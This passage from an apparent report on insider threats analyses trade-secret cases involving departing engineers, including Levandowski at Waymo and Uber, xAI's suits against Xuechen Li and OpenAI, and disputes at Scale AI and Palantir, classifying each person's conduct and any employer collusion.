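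The drawings and the Nevada document turned out to be weaker evidence than they first seemed. The Nevada document referred to Spider, a design Uber had abandoned in October 2016 without completing a working prototype. Waymo's expert witness had relied on both to predict that Uber's lidar would use a lens arrangement Waymo had patented, but Uber's design at the time, Fuji, did not use it.

Google had protected the server with encryption and regularly audited the list of people allowed to use it. Those measures limited access but did not stop an authorised user from copying thousands of files at once. In Alsup's account, the investigation began with the departures, and he mentions no alert at the time of the download. Levandowski wiped the laptop, but this did not hide the download, presumably because Google's servers kept their own records of his account's activity.

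### What Uber knew before it bought Otto

Levandowski was talking to Uber well before he took the files. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that he had spoken with an Uber executive and that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. Prosecutors said he discussed an investment or acquisition with Uber that fall, and that the talks intensified in December and January. On January 5, 2016, he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" the project's lidar technology at his new company.

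A week later, Uber executives emailed one another about a list of milestones for that company. One of them called the list "a high bar" but added that Levandowski was asking for a lot of money. Waymo alleged that he met senior executives at Uber's headquarters on January 14. He formed Otto the next day, while still employed at Google.

By January 29, two days after Levandowski resigned, Uber had received confidential information from him or his lawyer under an arrangement to defend jointly against a lawsuit. On February 22, Uber signed a term sheet with Otto, a preliminary agreement to buy the company. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms in *Order Re* (2017), a ruling on what evidence Uber had to hand over.

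The term sheet required Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to investigate "Bad Acts" by certain Otto employees. The term included stealing Waymo's trade secrets and breaking an agreement not to recruit its staff. If Uber then signed a binding purchase agreement, it would have to indemnify those employees against claims by their former employer. For Bad Acts committed before the signing, the indemnity covered only what an employee had truthfully disclosed to Stroz.

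An employee who had taken files therefore had a financial reason to confess, and Uber would bear the cost of any theft he confessed to. Uber could abandon the deal after seeing Stroz's first results, but once it signed the binding agreement, it could not refuse to complete the purchase because of an earlier theft.

Stroz interviewed Levandowski on March 22 and 23 and examined employees' devices and online storage. In early April it gave Uber's outside lawyers interim findings, including interview notes, data on the devices' contents and an oral report. Lawyers for Otto and Levandowski had redacted parts of the notes. The binding agreement is dated April 11, as is a formal joint defence agreement between Uber, Otto, Levandowski and another Otto executive. Stroz issued its final report in August, the month the sale closed and Levandowski became head of Uber's self-driving programme.

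A buyer might commission such an investigation, and offer protection to get honest answers, only to keep stolen files out of its business. But that buyer could also have told Levandowski to return anything he had taken, and Alsup found no evidence that Uber did so. He also noted that Uber could not produce any document showing a policy to keep Levandowski's knowledge of Google's work out of its lidar designs. Another former employee of the Google project had signed offer letters with Otto and Uber that barred him from bringing confidential information, but Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski.

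The judge concluded in May 2017 that Uber "knew or at least should have known" about the download when it brought Levandowski in. Waymo had not yet seen the Stroz report, which Uber and Levandowski argued was legally privileged. In June, the magistrate judge ordered Uber to produce it. Levandowski asked a federal appeals court to block its release, and the court refused on September 13, according to IPWatchdog's *Intervenor Not Entitled to Mandamus Relief on Discovery Dispute* (2017).

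### Whether the files reached Uber's designs

Uber replied that Waymo's files had never reached its servers and that its engineers had developed their lidar independently. Its searches had found none of the 14,000 files. Alsup thought this left an obvious gap, because Levandowski could have consulted the files on his own devices, and Uber's lawyer admitted that nothing had prevented him from doing so. Uber's account of how it developed its lidar also left out any meaningful contribution from Levandowski, whom it had hired to lead the programme. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, invoking his constitutional right against self-incrimination, and the judge did not count his silence against Uber.

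The design of Uber's Fuji lidar gave Waymo's case some support. It matched Waymo's on two specific features of the circuit boards, and Uber had no convincing explanation of how it had arrived at them. However, Alsup rejected Waymo's patent arguments and said that not all of its 121 claimed trade secrets qualified, dismissing one as "Optics 101". He found "serious questions" about whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets, a lower standard than finding that Waymo would probably win, and granted only limited relief.

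The case went to trial before a jury in February 2018, but the companies settled after five days. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation Fortune (2018) reported. It also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its self-driving hardware and software. *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018) noted that the settlement did not require Uber to admit guilt. Because the case settled, the jury never decided whether Uber had used the files.

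Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive after it bought Otto, expressed regret about how the company had handled the purchase. But he wrote in *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (Khosrowshahi, 2018) that he did not believe any trade secrets had made their way to Uber, or that Uber had used any of Waymo's proprietary information. In August 2019, after prosecutors charged Levandowski, Khosrowshahi said that "it sure looked like" the engineer had taken information from Google, according to *Uber CEO Says It ‘Sure Looked Like’ Levandowski Took Google’s Files* (Newcomer and Chang, 2019).

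An independent expert's findings also cast doubt on his denial about Uber's own technology. The companies had hired the expert to check Uber's software as part of the settlement, and Engadget reported in November 2019 that the expert had made "adverse findings" about parts of it. Uber described the findings as final in a securities filing quoted in Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*, and expected to have to pay for a licence or change the design. Waymo told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the findings further confirmed its claim that Uber had misappropriated its software.

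The expert's findings are hard to reconcile with Khosrowshahi's broad denial, but they provide little information about the 14,000 files. The findings concern software, while the designs at issue in the injunction ruling were for lidar hardware. Uber had also hired other engineers from Google's project, and when it described the findings, it did not trace the disputed functions to Levandowski.

### A guilty plea to one count of 33

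A grand jury indicted Levandowski on August 15, 2019, on 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets, each covering one file. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said he had stolen nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Google engineer indicted for stealing self-driving car secrets*. In March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to the last count, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32.

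That count concerned "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", an internal planning document for Project Chauffeur, Google's name for its self-driving project. The document set out quarterly goals, weekly metrics and technical problems, with notes on how the team had overcome earlier ones, according to Lidar News' *Anthony Levandowski Pleads Guilty in Google Case*. A competitor would have learned from it how far the project had got and where it was struggling.

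He also made admissions about the rest of the material, but these were narrower. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty* lists his admissions.

| Material | Files charged | What Levandowski admitted |
|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 files from SVN | 26 | Downloading them and moving them to his personal laptop |
| At least 20 files from Google Drive | 7, including the weekly updates | Downloading them for his personal benefit |
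| The weekly updates | 1 | Taking a trade secret to benefit himself and Uber, and opening it after he resigned |

Levandowski admitted the large download, but no court has found that the circuit board designs in it were trade secrets. In his 2017 order, Alsup said only that some of the information probably qualified. Troutman Pepper's *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2020) pointed out that the weekly updates were the only file Levandowski admitted taking to benefit someone other than Waymo. For sentencing, he agreed to value that document at between $550,000 and $1.5 million.

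Courthouse News reported that Levandowski downloaded this file after he resigned, but the indictment dates the download to January 11, 2016, 16 days before he left. His admission that he opened the file later may explain the discrepancy.

Alsup, who had also presided over the lawsuit, sentenced him on August 4, 2020, to 18 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also imposed a $95,000 fine and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2020), and the defence for a year of home confinement.

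The judge's main reason was deterrence. He said a sentence without prison would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets". He expected most people in Levandowski's position to take the risk if the worst outcome was home confinement. He also called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", which can only refer to the whole download. A judge may consider a defendant's wider conduct at sentencing, and prosecutors had presented evidence about all of it.

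Levandowski's lawyer argued that the government had not shown that Otto or Uber used the secrets. Alsup replied that Uber's design was probably going to be different and that many of the files had turned out to be "not too relevant". He still thought a competitor would find some of the material useful, and compared it to having a rival football team's game plan. These remarks were more favorable to Uber than his 2017 order, in which he had pointed to matching features in the two designs. However, he was discussing the seriousness of the crime, and his remarks did not settle whether Uber had used the files.

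Alsup let Levandowski delay his prison sentence until the COVID-19 pandemic eased. Levandowski never served it, because President Donald Trump pardoned him on January 20, 2021, in a group of 73 pardons that the White House (2021) announced. His admissions about the files still stood after the pardon. Levandowski's supporters included the investor Peter Thiel and one of his own defence lawyers, Miles Ehrlich, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*.

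### Levandowski's category and his authority

Levandowski was an active non-violent insider. He used his own access to copy files, then wiped the laptop, and he used no force. He admitted copying the files but admitted his purpose only for the Google Drive files. His intent in taking the 14,000 designs is inferred, but the wiped laptop and his plan to replicate the technology are strong evidence for it.

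The main theft was abrupt, because he took almost all the material in one download. He took the Google Drive files a few at a time over about three months, which fits the definition of protracted theft. The one file in his guilty plea was among these, so a classification based only on the conviction would miss the abrupt theft.

Levandowski differed from Ding mainly in authority. Ding was a mid-level engineer with wide access, while Levandowski led a team and had been with the project from its start. But he needed only a login to download the files. There is no evidence that he ordered a subordinate to hand over files or approved an exception to a security rule, as the headquarters manager in the IAEA's example does. His seniority probably helped him judge which files were worth taking, but through knowledge rather than authority.

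The senior engineer's standing with colleagues may have done more damage after he left. In June and July 2016, a manager who dealt with lidar suppliers exported five documents from Google Drive, and a manufacturing engineer exported three. Both then joined Otto. The manager swore that he had exported the documents for his job at Google and had kept no copies. No court decided whether either man had done anything wrong.

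If they did take documents for Otto, they were insiders colluding with an external adversary, Levandowski. He had lost his access and authority in January, but former colleagues were still willing to follow him, and a company cannot end that kind of influence by closing an account.

### When a future employer becomes an external adversary

Levandowski admitted that he meant the weekly updates to benefit Uber as well as himself but, as in Ding's case, an intended beneficiary is not necessarily a partner in the theft. It is not in itself malicious to recruit a rival's engineer, or to negotiate to buy his new company before he has left his job to run it.

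A future employer becomes an external adversary when it asks for stolen material, helps someone take it, or knowingly accepts or conceals it. OpenAI's own conduct as the new employer was also at issue when a judge dismissed xAI's claims against it.

Levandowski took the last of the charged files on January 11, 2016. The evidence against Uber from before that date consists of talks about a deal. The talks show that he had a likely buyer when he downloaded the designs and that Uber wanted the skills of Google's lidar team, but not that anyone at Uber asked for files or knew he was taking them.

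The evidence from after his resignation is more serious. Uber was preparing for a lawsuit by January 29, although a company that hires a rival's leading engineer might expect one even if he brings nothing with him. In the February term sheet, Uber treated theft as a real possibility, but it could still have withdrawn if Stroz found any. Uber could reasonably count as an external adversary from April 11, 2016, at the earliest. By then its lawyers had Stroz's interim findings, and that day it committed to buying Otto and indemnifying employees for the thefts they had disclosed.

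Even that date depends on Uber having known about the files. Alsup found only that it "knew or at least should have known", so Uber may only have been careless, which would not make it an adversary in the nuclear sense. The finding was also provisional, and the case settled before a jury could rule on it.

April 11 was exactly three months after the last charged download. From then on, Uber could have knowingly profited from the theft, but it could not have helped carry it out. Levandowski is the only defendant in the indictment, and on the available evidence he took the files alone. Proof that an Uber executive had discussed the files with him in the fall of 2015 would make this a case of collusion.

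## Engineers who left xAI for OpenAI: the 2025 lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. It accused him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Four weeks later it sued OpenAI as well, for allegedly encouraging Li and others to steal. That second suit raised the question that the Waymo settlement left open, whether a new employer had taken part in a theft. Judge Rita Lin, who has both cases in the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good in June 2026, and xAI has appealed. She has not decided whether Li stole anything.

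### Li's last weeks at xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. According to xAI's complaint against Li, his job gave him access to components in every part of the company's technology. Most of what follows is alleged in that complaint.

xAI had given Li shares and options as part of his pay. In June 2025 it arranged for him to sell some of the shares for more than $4.7 million, and in July, after he asked for more cash, it arranged a second sale for $2.2 million. He received the money from the second sale on July 25. The same day, xAI alleges, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled.

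xAI says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Renaming a file or packing it into a compressed archive can make it harder for monitoring software to recognise. Li resigned on July 28. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all.

xAI alleges that before Li resigned, he had accepted a job at OpenAI starting August 19. OpenAI says it offered him the job on July 28 and that he had accepted by August 1. Both accounts can be true if he accepted and resigned on the same day. By OpenAI's dates, Li copied the files three days before he had an offer, although he was already in touch with an OpenAI recruiter and may have expected one.

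xAI discovered the upload on August 11, during what it calls a routine review of logs from security software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, far sooner than Google discovered what Levandowski and Ding had taken. But Li had already left, and he was due to start at OpenAI eight days later. xAI describes the software as designed to detect and prevent such transfers, and in this case it seems only to have recorded one.

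In its August complaint, xAI described the files vaguely as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. By the hearing in early September, it was accusing Li of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Source code can show a competitor how a company builds and trains its models, but running Grok would also require the model weights.

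### The August meetings

xAI emailed Li a demand for the files on the day it found the upload. It says he changed the password to the account that held them later that day. He also hired a criminal defence lawyer, who accompanied him to meetings with xAI on August 14 and 15 at the offices of its law firm. According to xAI, Li admitted there that he had taken the files intentionally and tried to cover his tracks, and he gave the company a handwritten statement to that effect.

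On August 18, Li signed an agreement that allowed xAI's forensic experts to copy and search his devices and accounts. As a sign of good faith, he had already let the company hold, but not open, two laptops and a phone. He supplied passwords, but not the one for the account with the uploaded files. A week after Li changed that password, his lawyer said Li did not remember it. xAI also says it found other accounts that he had not disclosed, some of which held its material.

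xAI calls the theft "beyond dispute" because of the handwritten statement. For now, though, the admission is itself an allegation, because Li made it privately to his former employer's lawyers and the public knows of it through xAI's complaint. If the statement matches xAI's description, it would be strong evidence at a trial that he took the files and hid what he was doing. xAI's account of the meetings does not include an admission that he took them for OpenAI or sent them to anyone.

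The missing password makes it harder to find out what happened to the copies. It suggests Li had something to hide, but someone who already expected a criminal case might also have withheld it on a lawyer's advice.

### The restraining order and the FBI investigation

On August 27, the day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li and his home, car and hotel room. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks, bank receipts and a flash drive. These details come from Li's court filings, as summarised in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, part of the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary on the two suits. Li has since received formal notice that he is the subject of a federal criminal investigation.

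At a hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but warned that, given the investigation, parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Lin issued the order that day. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, supply the passwords, and list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information.

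The order also barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never started work there.

Lin wrote that the evidence met the requirements for a temporary order. Lin made this provisional judgment five days after the complaint, without a trial, and Li's lawyer had not tried to prevent the order altogether.

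Li's reported replies have mostly been about what he can be forced to disclose. A list of the accounts that held the files would confirm that he had possessed and moved them, which prosecutors would need to show. His lawyers called xAI's demands "wide-ranging, broad-sweeping discovery" designed to give law enforcement evidence for its case. On September 9, Lin ruled that he had to give a deposition and answer xAI's written questions, but could invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. She also allowed xAI to start seeking evidence from third parties.

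Lin scheduled a hearing for December 2, 2025, on a preliminary injunction, which would last longer than the restraining order. No ruling from that hearing appears to be public. As of late February 2026, the lawsuit against Li was ongoing and the FBI investigation was open, according to Belanger (2026) in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, which mentions no criminal charges. The suit still appears to be undecided.

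### The eight employees in the suit against OpenAI

xAI filed its suit against OpenAI on September 24, 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). xAI said OpenAI had singled out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they could reach its source code, and had offered them large sums to steal it.

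In its formal answer the following week, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had improperly encouraged anyone to leave. It also said that Li had never joined the company and that its recruiter's messages were routine.

The allegations against the eight people differ greatly. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) and Belanger's article together cover the allegations against all eight.

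| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Category if the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded the entire source code base to a personal cloud account | Active non-violent insider |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting to a personal device | Active non-violent insider |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information from them | Unclear |
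| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and failed | No longer an insider |
| A finance executive | Knew xAI's data centre plans and took a job at OpenAI | None |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | None |

Only Li and Fraiture are accused of secretly copying files. Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby Apple devices. In the recording, Musk discussed xAI's product plans and commercial contracts. Fraiture says he deleted everything before he started at OpenAI. If he did, OpenAI is less likely to have benefited, but he would still have taken the files.

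The two employees with the work chats are harder to classify. According to Courthouse News Service, they admitted keeping the chats and sharing information from them with a third party whom xAI did not identify. If the messages reached their phones in the ordinary course of work, they may not have copied anything secretly. The third party could have been a competitor, a lawyer or a friend, so it is unclear whether the employees helped an adversary.

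The employee who tried to open a document about data centres had already moved to OpenAI and no longer had permission to see it, and the attempt failed. Under the nuclear definitions, this person was an outsider by then.

xAI's complaint about the finance executive was that he had learned about AI data centres at xAI and then worked on them for OpenAI. When xAI contacted him about confidentiality, he replied with obscenities. xAI treated the reply as a sign of guilt, but an angry former employee might react that way whether or not he had used any secrets. Two of the eight people in the complaint had done nothing except change jobs.

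### The legal test for a new employer

A company can be liable under the federal trade secrets statute if it uses a stolen secret, acquires one that it knows or has reason to know was obtained improperly, or induces another company's employee to break a duty of secrecy. An employer may also be responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work, so a new employee who used stolen files to write code could make the company liable even if no manager had asked for the files.

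Hiring someone who had taken files does not by itself make the company liable. Some American states recognise the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court assume that a person in a similar new job will use the old employer's secrets. California rejects the doctrine because it would stop people from changing jobs, much like the non-compete agreements that the state does not permit. OpenAI, according to its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI's complaint relied on this doctrine without naming it.

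OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the suit before either side had gathered evidence for a trial. Lin therefore considered only whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable.

### The February ruling

The day before a hearing in early February 2026, Lin gave her tentative view of the argument that OpenAI must have used the information because a former xAI employee who had it now worked there. She wrote that this argument was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

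On February 24, she dismissed the complaint and gave xAI three weeks to revise it. She objected mainly that xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced the copying, relying mostly on timing and on one recruiter. Li and Fraiture had both allegedly copied files while exploring a move to OpenAI, and the recruiter had dealt with both men and used Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

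The messages to Li were xAI's most specific evidence. The recruiter had sent him a link to a cloud storage location, and he later uploaded the source code to his own cloud account. OpenAI said the link led to a packet about employee benefits, and Lin treated the two storage locations as unrelated. Four hours after Li took the code, the recruiter wrote him "nw!". xAI read this as "no way!", an excited reaction to the theft. OpenAI said it stood for "no worries". Lin decided that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that anyone at OpenAI had requested or gained access to the files.

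OpenAI's reading is also the more natural one, since "nw" is a common abbreviation for "no worries". xAI quoted from the conversation, so it had evidently seen at least part of it. If the recruiter had asked for code in that part, xAI's lawyers would surely have quoted the request instead.

xAI also failed to show that OpenAI had used anything. Li never worked there, and there were no facts suggesting that Fraiture had drawn on the files in his new job. xAI had itself asked for the order that kept Li out of OpenAI. The order protected its code in the short term, but it also removed the possibility of arguing that Li had used the code as an OpenAI employee.

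Lin also gave a practical reason for the rule. If a company were liable for what a new employee did before arriving, even if the material was never used, it would risk a lawsuit whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job.

This approach is difficult because the rival holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. Beck Reed Riden points out that an outsider can hardly tell whether a stolen training method has influenced a large language model, and that even developers don't fully understand how their models work. A company might therefore use a stolen method without leaving any sign that would get a lawsuit past this stage.

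Courts have sometimes accepted indirect evidence. In 2019, a judge in the same district granted the self-driving company WeRide a preliminary injunction against a rival started by former staff. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert thought the rival could not have developed this ability independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in an unusual position that matched WeRide's code. xAI had no comparable sign that OpenAI's models had changed after the departures. Such evidence would be hard to find because AI companies release improved models so often.

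In March, xAI asked for six more months to investigate. Lin refused and said xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

### The interview presentation

xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was after secrets connected with Grok 4, a model xAI had released in July 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). In this version, OpenAI obtained the information by asking Li to talk about his work, whether or not it ever received the files.

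OpenAI made its offer on July 28, so Li almost certainly gave the presentation while he was still employed at xAI. He had current knowledge of an unreleased or newly released model, a duty to keep that knowledge confidential, and a reason to impress his audience. An engineer trying to impress will tend to describe his best recent work, which for someone in Li's position was probably secret.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case for the second time. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging the theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Interviewers routinely ask experienced candidates about earlier jobs, and candidates can usually answer by describing the kind of problem they worked on, their part in solving it and anything the company has published. An interviewer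 who asks is inviting a breach of confidence only if they want the confidential details.

xAI also had to show that OpenAI recognised any secrets it heard. Lin found no facts suggesting that its engineers knew Li might have disclosed confidential information, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At most, xAI had described a company that passively received information, which the statute does not prohibit, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, summarised the ruling.

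This part of the decision is less obvious than the part about interview questions, because the statute also covers a company that has "reason to know" of the impropriety. An AI researcher who hears an unpublished training method from a competitor's current employee might well suspect that it is confidential. To use that argument, xAI would probably have had to identify what Li disclosed and explain why his listeners should have recognised it as secret. Lin considered the complaint speculative.

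The judge dismissed the claims with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file them again, and wrote that another attempt would be "futile". A court could still rule against the hiring company in a case with different facts. A recruiter who told a candidate to bring code, or a manager who made a job conditional on unpublished results, would be asking for the secret itself. An interviewer who kept pressing for exact settings after the candidate had said they were confidential might be doing the same.

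### The appeal and the request for fees

xAI gave notice of its appeal on July 13, 2026. Within hours, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed". It says xAI's real aim was to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Apple had brought its own trade secrets suit against OpenAI only days earlier.

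Losing twice does not prove that xAI acted in bad faith. Courts rarely award legal fees for bad faith, and most require both that the claim lacked a reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive. In 2019 the appeals court that covers California reversed a fee award because even a meritless claim was not enough without evidence of such a motive. Li's alleged theft gave xAI at least some reason for suspicion, but the two departures with no alleged theft were weak grounds for a lawsuit. No outcome of the appeal or the fee request appears to be public.

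### Copying files and describing work

If xAI's account is accurate, Li was an active non-violent insider when he copied the files. xAI alleges that he had authorised access, took the material secretly and tried to remove the traces, but it does not allege any force. His seniority as an early engineer mattered mainly because it gave him wide access.

The alleged theft was abrupt, since xAI says the copying happened on a single day. But xAI also says that Li uploaded its material to other accounts, and if he did so repeatedly over a longer period, the theft would be protracted.

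Li's interview presentation was at most the act of a passive insider if he spoke from memory. If he showed slides that reproduced internal documents or code, preparing them would count as copying, which is the act of an active insider.

xAI did not allege enough to make Li even a passive insider. He would have had to knowingly disclose confidential information to someone who wanted it for a malicious purpose. If OpenAI's engineers asked an ordinary question and did not realise that the answer contained secrets, they were not an adversary and Li was not a passive insider, though he might still have broken his confidentiality agreement. Lin's phrase about passive receipt describes OpenAI's role in the conversation, so it does not determine whether Li was a passive insider.

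The copying does not prove that Li's presentation contained secrets, or that the presentation was his reason for copying. He could have given a harmless talk and then taken the code for his own use, or revealed a great deal in the interview without copying anything.

### Collusion, and what is still undecided about Li

OpenAI colluded with Li only if it took part before or during the copying, and Lin's test for inducement is close to this. After two revised complaints, xAI had not alleged facts that met that test, so the collusion claim currently lacks adequate support. The evidence is weaker than it was against Uber, which had its investigators' interim findings on Levandowski before it committed to buying his company.

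Lin decided only that xAI's allegations were insufficient, and OpenAI's employees did not have to testify, so the rulings do not settle whether anyone at OpenAI asked for xAI's trade secrets. A higher court could revive the suit, and xAI might then obtain OpenAI's internal messages about Li's recruitment.

Based on the available allegations, Li and Fraiture each seem to have acted alone. They dealt with the same recruiter and allegedly took files at around the same time, but two people who moved between the same companies in the same summer could easily have both in common.

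In her February order, Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees". She did not rule on those claims, because OpenAI was the only defendant in that case. In the suit against Li, a court would still have to decide whether the files contained trade secrets and whether he took them as xAI alleges.

Li's purpose will probably be the hardest part to prove. He had just received about $7 million and was about to join a competitor, which suggests that he did not need to sell the code but might have wanted to use it in his new job. The deleted logs and changed password suggest he knew he should not have the files, but they don't show what he planned to do with them. The best evidence may be in the account whose password he says he forgot, or on the devices the FBI seized.

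## Other companies' lawsuits over departing staff, 2025 and 2026

Six days after xAI sued Xuechen Li, Scale AI filed a similar suit against a former manager and his new employer, Mercor. The software company Palantir sued two engineers in October 2025, and Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. None of these cases has reached trial, though a judge in Palantir's case has made provisional findings about who took what. The other two still consist almost entirely of allegations and denials.

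### Scale AI's customer documents

Scale AI prepares the data that companies use to train AI models, and Mercor is a smaller competitor. Eugene Ling, Scale's head of engagement management, joined Mercor in August 2025. Scale sued on September 3.

Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents on customer strategy and other confidential matters to a personal Google Drive while he was in touch with Mercor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Ling allegedly met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale, and discussed Scale's products and business strategies with other Mercor employees. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Scale AI Sues Ex-Employee and Rival Mercor Over Alleged Theft*, Ling downloaded many of the files the day after he met Foody, and he pitched Mercor to one of Scale's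 largest customers before he left.

The documents covered customers and how to sell to them, so they could help a rival win a contract but not train a model.

Scale also claims that Ling shared the files with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor denies looking at them. It told TechCrunch that Ling had "old documents" in a personal Drive and that six days earlier it had offered to have him destroy them. Ling apologised but denied any bad intent.

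*Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* (Bort, 2025) reports that Scale sued Mercor for misappropriating trade secrets but sued Ling, the former employee, only for breach of contract. A court could therefore hold Ling liable for keeping the documents without deciding whether they were trade secrets. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

If Scale is right, Ling was an active non-violent insider. He would also have colluded with Mercor if its staff asked for the documents or knew he was taking them. If Mercor is right, he may not fit any category.

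### Palantir and the engineer who photographed her screen

Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to governments and companies, sued former employees Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen on October 30, 2025, for allegedly stealing documents to help launch a "copycat" rival, Percepta. Palantir said in its complaint that both had access to its "crown jewels", including source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Says Top AI Engineers Stole Secrets for ‘Copycat’* (2025). In December, Palantir added Percepta's chief executive, Hirsh Jain, as a defendant. He is also a former Palantir employee and is not related to Radha Jain.

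The evidence was narrower than the complaint. When Palantir asked for a preliminary injunction, it accused only Cohen of breaking her own confidentiality agreement. In *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al*, Judge J. Paul Oetken set out in February 2026 what she had done.

Cohen accepted Percepta's job offer on February 17, 2025, and resigned a week later. That day, she sent herself several documents on Slack, downloaded them to her phone and deleted them from her laptop. In the three days around her resignation, she opened 62 documents in Palantir's sales library, more than in the previous four months combined, including some about industries she had never worked in. She also photographed customer presentations, workflow designs and other material on her laptop screen. Her last day was March 4.

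Cohen did not dispute the copying. She testified that she had sent herself the documents for work and that having them on her phone helped when she was travelling. But she could not say why she needed those particular documents or how she had used them, and Judge Oetken found her explanation too vague. The defendants also argued that she had since returned everything, that some of it was not confidential, and that none of it had reached Percepta. Oetken found no evidence that Percepta or its backer, the venture capital firm General Catalyst, held any Palantir material. But he thought some of what Cohen took was probably confidential, such as a plan for how a major healthcare customer could use AI.

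The judge barred Cohen from using or disclosing Palantir's information and barred both Jains from recruiting its staff, but he let all three keep working at Percepta. Palantir's non-compete clause was broad enough to keep the two women out of almost any AI company. When asked which jobs they could take at Percepta, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer. The court unsealed the opinion in March 2026, according to Law360's *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain et al* (2025), and no later ruling appears to be public.

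Cohen admitted copying the files, but the judge has only provisionally inferred her purpose. If the inference is correct, she was an active non-violent insider. She copied the files within a few days, so the theft was closer to abrupt than protracted. She had already accepted Percepta's offer by then, but there is no evidence that anyone there asked for documents, so there is little support for collusion.

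Palantir's systems raised an alert when she sent herself the Slack files, but Palantir did not sue for another eight months. The judge accepted that Palantir had only a vague idea of Percepta's business until Percepta launched publicly in October 2025.

Neither Jain fits an insider category based on these findings. Hirsh Jain left Palantir in August 2024, so he was no longer an insider when he recruited the two women. Radha Jain apparently still worked there when she suggested colleagues he might hire and described how Palantir attracted staff. In the same exchange, Hirsh Jain said he was "down to pillage the best devs" at the company.

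She knowingly gave an outsider inside information, which he wanted for recruiting staff. Poaching staff may break a contract, but it is not theft or sabotage, so she does not count as a passive insider.

### Files that someone keeps but never uses

Mercor's version of the Ling dispute is a common situation, in which someone changes jobs and still has old work files in a personal account. The classification depends on the person's intent when copying the files, because that is when they had access.

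If Ling saved the documents to work from home and then forgot about them, he may have broken a company rule, but he acted without stealth or harmful intent, so he fits none of the categories. If he saved them the day after meeting Foody because he wanted them for his new job, he was an active non-violent insider even if he never opened them again. Secretly taking the files is enough for that category, just as a jury could convict Linwei Ding without evidence that he had sent his documents to anyone.

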